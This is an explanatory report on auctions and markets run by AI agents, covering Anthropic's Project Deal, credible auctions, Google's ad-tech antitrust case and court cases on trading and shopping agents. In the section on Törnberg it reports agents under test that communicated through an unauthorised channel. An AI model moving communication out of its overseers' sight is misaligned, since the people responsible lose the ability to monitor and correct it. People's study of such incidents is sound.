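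The call market was the best format for three of the four models, although it isn't strategy-proof. Its price lies halfway between a bid and an ask, so a buyer can sometimes pay less by bidding less. Its advantage is that a program does the matching and each agent only has to submit a number. The results support designers over critics, since changing the rules raised the average gain by as much as 32 percentage points without changing the agents. But Claude did better in the continuous auction, where Gemini did worst, so a designer may need to know which models will take part. Chupilkin tested only one small set of values. The formats also differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order of moves from that of the matching rule.

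### When one side has the stronger model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods, whereas researchers invented the goods in both of these experiments. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in the company's chat system without consulting the person it represented.

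Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and people exchanged goods according to the deals made in only one of them. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. A second version also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

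People represented by the stronger model, Opus, got better deals. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented its owner and for $38 when Haiku did. Participants averaged between five and six deals in each version, so the price differences add up to roughly $15 a person. Opus users also completed about two more deals than Haiku users.

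Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate preference. The volunteers were also trading spare belongings with colleagues, and people might look more closely at the price of a car. But these participants could compare all four sets of results, while most buyers never see what a better agent would have paid.

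Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on whether items sold or, after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set, on the sale price. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. If this holds more widely, people with weaker agents would have to pay for a better model to catch up. Tomašev and colleagues expect this kind of competition to push agents into ever faster and more frequent negotiation, with the largest gains going to users who can afford the most computing power.

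The rules of the market affect how much these differences matter. Haggling rewards skill, but in a second-price auction a weak model that correctly bids its user's value does as well as a strong one. Strategy-proof rules can therefore reduce inequality between users and save them effort. They can't help a model that fails to follow simple instructions, such as the smallest model in Shah and colleagues' auctions.

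They also can't correct an agent's mistakes about what its principal wants. One agent in Anthropic's market guessed its principal's taste very accurately but didn't know what he owned, and it bought a snowboard identical to one he already had. Magentic Marketplace gave agents a written list of what each customer wanted, so its measures of customers' gains leave out such mistakes.

### When fairness becomes a formula

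Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal credits will offset differences between agents. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division is fair if nobody would rather have another person's goods and leftover credits than their own.

Suppose two users each have 100 credits and each buys 100 hours of computing at one credit an hour. They have the same goods, so neither envies the other and the division passes the formal test. But if one user's agent needs an hour for each task and the other's needs two, the first user gets 100 tasks done and the second gets 50, so much of the inequality remains. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents may bid better and make better use of what they buy. Dworkin's own theory adds a form of insurance for people with greater needs. A marketplace could similarly give extra credits to users with weaker agents,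 but users would then have a reason to make their agents look weak.

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, examines this kind of mismatch between the goals of policymakers and those of an economic design, using the redesign of the algorithm that assigns children to Boston's public schools. She draws on a distinction in political philosophy between ideal theory, the study of what a just society would look like, and non-ideal theory, the study of what to do about the injustices of an existing one. She argues that a mechanism can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice in a setting full of racial and distributive injustice, and that this may make it harder for the people affected to object on moral grounds. She calls mechanism design in this role a "technology of depoliticization".

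Deferred acceptance illustrates the problem. It guarantees that no child loses a place at a school to someone with lower priority there. Suppose schools give priority to children who live nearby, in a city where decades of segregation shaped who lives near the good schools. The algorithm will follow those priorities exactly, so its assignments will be fair in the sense the designers defined. But proving this doesn't address a parent's objection that the priorities themselves are unjust.

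A defender can reply that the priorities are an input, which officials can change without touching the algorithm. Writing them down also exposes them to criticism, whereas an informal process might hide them. On this view, economists can explain what each rule would do and leave the choice to elected officials, without having to choose a theory of justice themselves. Strategy-proofness can also serve fairness. In their 2006 work on Boston's schools, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Alvin Roth and Tayfun Sönmez described it as a form of "equal access". Under the city's old mechanism, parents who knew how to rank schools strategically could get better places than parents who ranked them honestly.

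This is a good answer where officials understand the options and the public can hold them responsible. Parents in Boston could complain to a school committee. In a private marketplace for AI agents, the owner chooses the formula, and the users may never see it because their agents do the trading. If it is unfair, they may be able to do little except leave. Hitzig's objection is therefore stronger for these marketplaces than for the public schools she wrote about.

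### Agents that can be copied

A marketplace that gives participants equal credits must also decide who counts as a participant. If every agent receives 100 credits, an owner who makes nine copies of an agent has 1,000. Game theorists call this kind of problem false-name bidding and have designed some auctions that resist it. A marketplace can also give credits to people instead of agents, if it can identify the people. Two papers from November 2026 argue that because agents differ from people in ways like this, choosing among known auctions is not enough.

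Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, start from the observation that human institutions bundle several things together. A plumber has the skill, does the work, answers for it and gets paid. With software, an owner can copy the skill without copying the bank account, the debts or the contracts. The paper describes three arrangements for an agent that plans routes and has been copied:

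| Arrangement | What the copy is | Who owes the work | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | An independent participant | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed capacity | A skill that a temporary program uses for one job | The temporary program | The owner of the original |
| Succession | A member of the original agent's "lineage" | The whole lineage jointly | The member that does the job |

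In a simulation, 16 suppliers and 16 copies planned 64 routes under each of three arrangements. The routes and completion times were identical, and only the economic facts differed. The market had 24 participants under licensing and 40 under each of the other two arrangements. An equal-credit rule would therefore have given the copies' owners extra credits under those two.

Every job in the simulation succeeded, however, so it didn't test what happens when a job fails, which is probably when the arrangements matter most. Under licensing, the temporary program owes the work but has no account, so a client whose job went wrong could collect nothing unless another rule made the owner liable. The context objection raised the same problem with fines. Under succession, the client could turn to the other members of the lineage.

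The paper shows that people could create new institutions for copied agents, but it doesn't show that they need to. It has no results on efficiency or incentives, and Gurney and Morstatter accept that a careful search might lead back to familiar institutions. Parts of the succession arrangement resemble existing law on dividing companies. A mechanism designer could also treat who may participate as another rule to choose.

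Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) is more about how groups of agents should govern themselves and answer to people than about new forms of exchange. It opens with an example from July 2026, reported that August by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents under test communicated through a channel that nobody had authorised. Code therefore limits behaviour only as well as people build it. Törnberg argues that responsibility has to rest with the identifiable people or organisations that operate agents, because owners can copy or replace the agents themselves.

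Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions. Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. People should be able to challenge whoever holds authority, and jobs with conflicting aims should be separate. Agents that judge the same thing should judge it independently, and institutions should reward those who find and correct errors. People should set the goals, and they should revise the rules as they learn how agents respond.

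His examples come from scientific publishing, but several of the principles apply to markets. Ten shopping agents that run on the same model and recommend the same restaurant provide little more evidence than one. The governance graph for Cournot markets gave a wrongly fined firm no way to appeal, although the principle about authority would require one. These principles are much less precise than a theorem, and they can conflict. For example, agents that share more information may coordinate better but judge less independently.

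Törnberg doesn't assume that rules developed for people will work for agents. He wants researchers to put matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results, much as Chupilkin did with trading formats. He also designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that publishes its rules in machine-readable form and records its decisions in a public log. He accepts that such experiments can show whether agents keep to the goals people set for them, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

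## Advertising exchanges whose owner also takes part

Törnberg's advice to separate jobs with conflicting aims applies to online advertising, where programs run some of the world's largest auctions. Global spending on digital advertising was $424 billion in 2023 and could reach $605 billion in 2027, according to a court opinion summarised in The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Google runs an ad exchange and also acts for many of the sellers and buyers who use it. In April 2025, US District Judge Leonie Brinkema of the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two of the markets involved. The case tests the context objection because Google's software mostly worked as Google designed it to, and the dispute was over whose interests the design served.

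### How an exchange sells one impression

An impression is a single showing of an ad to one person. When a reader opens a news page, programs sell the space on it in a fraction of a second:

1. The reader's browser contacts the publisher's ad server, the program that chooses an ad for each space.
2. The ad server offers the space to one or more exchanges, with some information about the page and the reader.
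3. Each exchange asks advertisers' buying tools for bids. These programs estimate what the impression is worth to each advertiser they represent.
4. The exchange picks a winner, subtracts its fee and sends the resulting offer to the ad server.
5. The ad server compares the offers with one another and with ads the publisher has sold directly, then sends the winning ad to the reader.

Google owns a major product at every stage. Its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), acts for publishers. Its exchange, AdX, runs auctions and charges publishers 20% of the price. Its buying tools, such as Google Ads, bid for advertisers. In 2016 a Google executive asked colleagues whether owning all of these products was a problem, and compared it to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

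Suppose a rival exchange offers a publisher $6 for a thousand impressions, and Google's exchange, AdX, offers $5. An ad server designed only to serve the publisher's interests would choose the $6 offer. But AdX's $5 offer is what remains of a $6.25 sale after Google takes a $1.25 fee, so Google loses that fee if its own ad server chooses the rival.

### The contested rules

Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. Publishers had to use DFP to get real-time bids from AdX, which they wanted because so many advertisers used Google Ads. Google could therefore write rules into DFP that publishers disliked without losing many publishers. Brinkema rejected a third monopoly claim, about networks for advertisers, and did not find that Google's acquisitions of DoubleClick and another advertising firm were anticompetitive on their own (National Law Review, *Court Declines to Order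 AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*). Google disputes the findings about its publisher tools. It said in a statement printed in AdExchanger's *Google is found guilty of operating an ad tech monopoly* (2025) that publishers have plenty of choice and choose its products because they are "simple, affordable and effective".

One of the contested rules, First Look, let AdX buy an impression before any other exchange could make a live bid. AdX only had to beat a price that stood in for its rivals' bids, often the average they had paid in the past. Suppose a rival has paid $3 on average but would pay $6 to reach this reader. If AdX receives a single bid of $4, it wins the impression for $3, and the rival never gets to bid. (This example and the next leave out fees.) Google argued that publishers still earned more than under the older system, in which an ad server tried exchanges in a fixed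 order.

Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code in a web page collects live bids from several exchanges before the page contacts DFP. They entered the best of these bids in DFP as the price AdX had to beat. AdX therefore had the best rival bid before it made its own, while its rivals had no information about AdX's bids. This advantage is known as Last Look.

Last Look could also give an ad space to an advertiser who had not bid the most. Rival exchanges mostly ran second-price auctions at the time, so the offer they submitted was their second-highest bid. Suppose a rival exchange receives bids of $10 and $6 and submits an offer of $6. AdX has one bid of $7 and wins by paying slightly more than $6. If all three advertisers had bid in one second-price auction, the one bidding $10 would have won and the publisher would have received $7. Google maintained that Last Look was a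 by-product of the way publishers connected header bidding to DFP, not something it had designed. Brinkema still counted it among the practices that harmed competition.

Knowing the price to beat also helped AdX decide when to cut its fee, a practice Google called dynamic revenue share. Suppose an advertiser will pay $10 on AdX, so a 20% fee leaves $8 for the publisher, but a rival exchange offers $8.50. AdX can cut its fee to 14%, pay the publisher $8.60 and win. It can then charge 26% on another $10 sale where rivals offer much less, and pay that publisher $7.40. AdX's average fee is still 20%. But if both impressions belong to the same publisher, it receives $16. With a constant 20% fee, it would have received $8.50 from the rival for the first impression and $8 from AdX for the second, or $16.50.

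In a separate lawsuit, Texas and other states accuse Google of altering the bids themselves under a programme called Project Bernanke. Suppose two Google Ads customers bid $10 and $8, and the best bid from anyone else is $5. If Google Ads passes on both bids, the publisher receives $8. The states allege that Google Ads suppressed the $8 bid, so the publisher received $5, but still charged the winning advertiser $8. They say it put the remaining $3 into a pool, which it used to raise its bids in auctions it would otherwise have lost. They also say Google misled publishers and advertisers about how its auctions worked. Google denies wrongdoing.

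By 2019 most rival exchanges had switched to first-price auctions, and AdX did the same that year. Google also ended Last Look, which would have been even more valuable under the new format, since an advertiser who can see that the best rival bid is $4 never has to pay much more than $4. But at the same time Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which prohibited publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Many publishers had been doing this, partly to offset Google's advantages and partly to keep its rivals in business.

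Google said a common minimum made the auction simpler and fairer, because an advertiser would face the same minimum price on every exchange. Publishers objected strongly, and Brinkema agreed that the rules took away one of their few ways to steer sales to Google's competitors. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that ending these rules would by itself lower AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, close to what rivals charge. Google had announced the rules, so publishers could know exactly how the auction worked but still could not avoid the cost.

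### A seller who can invent a bid

A seller who runs a second-price auction can raise the price with a fake bid, as an Ethereum block producer could. If the real bids are 10 and 4, the seller can claim the second bid was 9 and collect 9 instead of 4. The winner can't detect this, because it sees only its own bid and a price that an honest auction could have produced. If bidders suspect the seller always does this, they will treat the auction as first-price and bid below their values, and truthful bidding will no longer be a dominant strategy.

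In the week of Brinkema's remedies ruling in September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sued another large platform, Amazon, alleging that it "secretly inflated prices in its online search advertising auctions". Amazon "strongly disagrees", according to Marketing Brew's *Google won't have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, who also devised obvious strategy-proofness, published a theory of this problem in 2020. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no individual bidder would detect. Their trilemma is that an optimal auction, meaning one that gives the seller the highest expected revenue, cannot be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) sets out the three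 auctions that each achieve two of these properties:

| Optimal auction | Sealed bids, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

All three need a well-chosen reserve price, below which the seller won't sell. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A second-price auction without a reserve earns the seller about 33 on average. A reserve of 50 raises this to about 42, because the extra revenue when only one bidder values the item above 50 outweighs the revenue lost when neither does.

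The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and will notice if the seller charges a different price. The seller could give the item to a lower bidder instead, but would earn less.

The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer can't raise its expected revenue by pretending that a rival is still bidding. Suppose the price has reached 60 and only one bidder remains. The auctioneer could sell for 60 or bluff up to 70, but it doesn't know the bidder's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100. The bidder will stay until 70 with probability three quarters, so the bluff earns 52.50 on average. More generally, bluffing from a price p up to a price q earns q(100 − q)/(100 − p) on average, which falls as q rises above 50. Since the reserve is already 50, bluffing never raises the auctioneer's expected revenue. In a sealed second-price auction,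 by contrast, the seller has already seen the highest bid and knows exactly how far it can raise the price.

In 2019, AdX replaced an auction format that isn't credible with one that is, at least in this sense, because winners could now check that they had paid what they bid. But bidders had to predict their rivals' bids. Most of the language models that Shah and colleagues tested were much less accurate at this than at following a dominant strategy. An ascending auction would have kept honest bidding safe, but it can take many rounds of messages, which is a serious problem when the sale has to finish before a page loads.

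Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer also has a simpler motive than Google, because it wants the highest revenue from one sale and doesn't represent any of the bidders. Google gains when its exchange beats another exchange, and its buying tools bid in the auctions it runs. The proof that a first-price auction is credible doesn't cover an auctioneer that profits when a particular bidder wins and therefore shows that bidder the other bids.

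### Locking bids before anyone opens them

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. A commitment is a coded message that fixes a number without revealing it. The sender can later open it by revealing the number and a secret key, and anyone can check that they match the original message. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, used commitments to build a second-price auction that works roughly as follows:

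1. Each bidder sends a commitment to its bid and puts down a deposit. The auctioneer passes all the commitments on to all the bidders.
2. The bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer passes these on too. Everyone can now check the winner and the price. Anyone who refuses to open a commitment loses the deposit.

In the earlier example, the auctioneer can no longer see the bid of 10 and then invent a bid of 9. But it can still make up bidders in advance and commit them to bids of 5, 7, 9 and 12. Once it sees the real bids of 10 and 4, it can open the first three false bids, raising the price to 9, and leave the 12 sealed so the real bidder at 10 still wins. The deposit makes this unprofitable if it is larger than the gain of 5 and goes to someone other than the auctioneer. If the auctioneer has to open every false bid, the highest one acts only as a secret reserve price, and the auction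 already has the best reserve.

The required deposit depends on how much bidders' values vary. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that their auction is optimal, strategy-proof and credible when extremely high values are rare enough, as they are when values are evenly spread. If high values are somewhat more common, the auctioneer's possible gain from cheating can be made very small but not always zero. If they are more common still, the guarantee fails because an invented bid could raise the price by more than the deposit. The auction in the 2022 paper on bounded rounds overcomes this limit with more rounds. Bidders first commit to their bids, then quit in stages as a threshold rises past what they bid, so most never have to reveal an exact amount while still competing.

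Commitments also have to reach the bidders reliably. Ferreira and Weinberg's method can run on a blockchain that nobody can censor, but later researchers showed that any public broadcast channel is enough, according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026). The same paper describes an extension to some multi-item sales, such as identical items limited to one per buyer, and a proof that the extension fails for more complicated sales. An ad exchange would have to fit two rounds of messages, plus deposits, into a fraction of a second. Advertisers might not want competitors to see their losing bids.

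Such a system could have prevented some of what Google did, but not all. If every exchange had to commit to its offer before anyone opened one, AdX could not have had a Last Look. But First Look kept rivals from bidding at all, and a commitment can't prove that the ad server invited everyone. The system also would not have stopped the alleged changes to bids under Project Bernanke, because Google Ads would have made them before committing to the bids. And it could not have helped publishers with Unified Pricing Rules, since Google followed those rules exactly as announced.

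### The remedies in the United States and Europe

The US Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice among bids, and, if other measures failed, sell the rest of DFP. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all three requests. In her opinion, made public two weeks later, she accepted that the sale of AdX seemed "simple and elegant" in theory but found it would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" in practice, as National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports. She also held that distrust of Google alone could not justify a sale. Under an earlier ruling against Microsoft, the plaintiffs had to show a significant causal link between Google's unlawful conduct and its monopoly, and she concluded that they had not.

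Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that the judge also had practical concerns during the trial. She doubted that Google could find a credible buyer, since a sale to a company such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. An appeal could also delay a sale for years, by which time the market might have changed, whereas new rules of conduct could begin within a year.

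The rules she chose prohibit First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules for sales through exchanges, except those a publisher has negotiated directly with an advertiser. Google can't require publishers to use DFP and AdX together, and it must offer AdX's live bids to rival ad servers on the same terms as to its own ad server. It must also let Prebid, open-source software for header bidding, collect those bids. These measures reduce Google's control over who can compete, a problem that cryptography doesn't address.

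Brinkema's decision will also let publishers obtain AdX's bids, including losing ones, and a file for each ad that shows the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner was chosen. This is a legal version of credibility, because it lets publishers see changes that DFP used to make out of their sight. The file is weaker than a cryptographic proof, since Google's own software produces it. An independent monitor, assisted by a technical committee, will therefore have access to Google's source code, documents and employees.

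The rules will last six years, not the 15 the plaintiffs wanted, and will apply worldwide. They take effect 60 days after the court enters a final judgment. In mid-September 2026, the two sides still had to propose the wording of that judgment. Google said it would appeal the 2025 ruling on its publisher tools, and the Justice Department was considering its legal options.

In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for much the same conduct, favouring AdX through both its ad server and its buying tools. It also ordered Google to end its conflicts of interest, and its preliminary view was that only a sale of part of the business would achieve this. Google said it would appeal and offered changes that did not include a sale. Constantin (2026) points out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the American ruling left the two authorities at odds over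 the remedy.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the American ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. The plaintiffs had argued that Google could keep exploiting its control of every stage unless the court separated the stages. The analysis of cartel fines partly supports this concern. A sale of AdX would remove Google's reason to favour it, while conduct rules would leave that reason in place and rely on detection and penalties. But a sale alone would not make the auction honest, because an independent exchange could also invent a second bid.

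### Who guards the guardians

Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture was about enforcing rules, and its title came from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians. A designer may prohibit a move, but participants can still make it unless somebody stops them. Whoever enforces the rules also has interests, and may take bribes or do the job badly. A second guardian appointed to watch the first would need watching too. Hurwicz considered whether the chain could end with people who uphold the rules unwatched because they believe in them.

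The American remedy creates such a chain, in which a monitor watches Google, a judge supervises the monitor and an appeals court reviews the judge. Credible auctions can end the chain another way, by letting the people who would lose from cheating do the checking. An advertiser in a first-price auction has a financial reason to check for overcharges. The file for each ad lets publishers check too, provided they understand it and can complain to someone with power over Google.

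Critics also object to the role of mechanism design itself. In *Design choices* (2021), Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan describe it as one of the most pervasive yet least noticed influences on digital life. They argue that platforms use it to gain an information advantage over participants and to shift social costs onto others. Hitzig had a similar worry about Boston's school assignments. When a platform calls its own rules "optimal", a self-interested choice can look like neutral engineering.

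In the trilemma, an "optimal" auction is the one that earns the seller the most. The reserve of 50 in the example raises revenue, but a quarter of the time neither bidder values the item that highly and nobody gets it. A designer who cared about efficiency would sell to the highest bidder even then. The same mathematics works for either goal, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

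Defenders of mechanism design can answer that the same theory exposed the problem. Akbarpour and Li are mechanism designers, and their definition of credibility turns distrust of platforms into a precise test of which auctions let the owner cheat undetected. Economists' models also helped the court see how a common minimum price could protect a 20% fee. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanism design only serves platforms, but a weaker one to the complaint about power. The theory could identify lies that a bidder would never detect, but it took a lawsuit, with the power to demand internal documents, to make Google reveal whether it had told any. Even then, Brinkema criticised Google for failing to preserve its employees' chat messages.

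## Trading and shopping agents in court

A formal model of a mechanism specifies who takes part, what each participant may do, and which outcome follows, but the parties to a lawsuit can dispute all three. In Singapore, a trading firm and an exchange fought over whether trades between programs were binding. In California, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over whether a shopping agent may access a store's website if its user permits it but the store objects.

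### A sale at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the main market maker there, meaning that its program constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users could trade. B2C2, an English firm, was a market maker on the same exchange. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces their dispute to a forgotten software change:

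1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. By 19 April, few offers were left. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a price that its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.
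3. Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Once the cheaper offers had run out, that was B2C2's price.

In 13 trades, the two traders paid about 3,093 bitcoins for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoins at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

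Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". The exchange had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that this warning was not part of the contract. The appeal judges held, by four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

B2C2 still didn't get its bitcoins back. Their price had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought an order to return them would cause Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for money, and the judge put off deciding the amount.

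### Whose knowledge counts when programs deal

Quoine's main defence was that the two traders had made a mistake. A mistake can undo a contract if one side was wrong about a term and the other side knew it. Being wrong about the circumstances is usually not enough. In an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The sale was binding even if the farmer knew this, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer believed the contract promised old oats.

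The majority in Singapore thought the two traders had been wrong only about the circumstances, because they had assumed that the exchange would work properly. The judges still asked whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. Nobody at the firm knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed its program. They asked whether he had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone else running the program, learned before the trades.

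The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and did not know about Quoine's software failure. His choice was opportunistic but not sinister, so the trades stood.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. The prices were 250 times the market price, so such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance thought Quoine was therefore entitled to reverse the trades. The majority considered this question artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had kept no right to review the results.

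The majority's test applies to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An LLM agent may respond differently to identical offers, and its developer can't say in advance what it will accept, so the developer's state of mind would reveal little about a particular trade. The agent might write in its plan that a price must be an error and then accept it. The judgment doesn't settle whether the agent's principal would then count as knowing about the error. Written plans are also doubtful evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that their bidders' explanations failed to reflect a prompt that had improved their bids.

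Mance's test would be easier to apply to LLM agents because it doesn't depend on what any programmer knew. But it gives a clear answer only when the price is absurd. If an agent buys something for 30% less than the usual price, a reasonable trader might think the price was either an error or a bargain.

### Moves after the mechanism has ended

Under the exchange's published rules, the game ended when an order was filled. Quoine then made another move by cancelling the trades, and B2C2 sued. Participants who expect such moves may play differently from the start.

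Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction will learn only afterwards whether an item is worth 4 or 10 to them, with equal probability. The honest bid is the average, 7. If the highest rival bid is 8, the honest bidder loses and gains nothing. Suppose a court then lets buyers cancel any purchase they regret. The bidder can bid 10, win at a price of 8, keep the item if it is worth 10, and cancel if it is worth 4. This earns 1 on average, so the honest bid is no longer the best one, even though the auction's rules are the same.

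The law of mistake is narrow partly because people couldn't rely on a contract if the other side could escape whenever a deal turned out badly. The majority's decision also left the loss with Quoine, the exchange whose software had failed, unless it could recover the money from the two traders. Exchanges therefore have a reason to maintain their systems.

The main argument for the dissent is that a firm can profit from other people's software failures if absurd trades stand. An extreme fallback offer costs almost nothing to place, and in this case it earned B2C2 a profit of about 9.96 bitcoins per ether sold. The majority left open the possibility of relief if a programmer sets such a trap on purpose. But a firm can have a sound technical reason for a fallback price and also know that it might be very lucrative.

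### Who is bound by a program's contract

The Singapore judges readily accepted that two programs can make a contract. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. In their official comments, the drafters describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

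The Act gives people a limited right to undo their own errors. If someone orders 11 books instead of 1, and the seller's program offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the buyer can cancel by reporting it promptly and returning the books unused. The right covers an error that "the individual" made, but it is less clear whether that includes an error by the individual's shopping agent. The right doesn't apply when two companies' programs deal with each other.

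The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, is a template for national laws and has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. However, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

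This exception is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. The two traders in Singapore could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The court would then have had to decide what B2C2 should have known while its program traded unattended, and the model law doesn't specify how to decide that.

Principals have also had little success in blaming their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or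 whether the harm was foreseeable.

These rules partly settle who pays a fine, a question raised in the context objection. A court will usually hold the person or firm that used the agent responsible, which is simpler than applying the law on human agents, with its limits on authority. The claimant still has to find that person or firm, which must also have enough money to pay.

### A shopper's permission and a store's refusal

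Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next.

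Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

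Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant created security risks and that the company had ignored repeated requests to stop.

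Perplexity replied that its users were the ones visiting Amazon and should be free to choose their own AI. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said Amazon's real concern was its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see".

In the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever permission Amazon's customers had given (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the ban while it considered Perplexity's appeal. Organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier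 Foundation and Mozilla filed briefs supporting Perplexity.

On 4 August, a panel of three appeal judges lifted the ban. They concluded that the users had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably had not. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the panel's decision in place.

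Chesney had held that a store's refusal outweighs a customer's permission. The panel didn't need to decide whether that was correct because, in its view, Perplexity had not accessed the store at all. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the panel also limited its ruling to the evidence before it and set no general rule for AI agents. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that visits a store directly from its maker's own servers.

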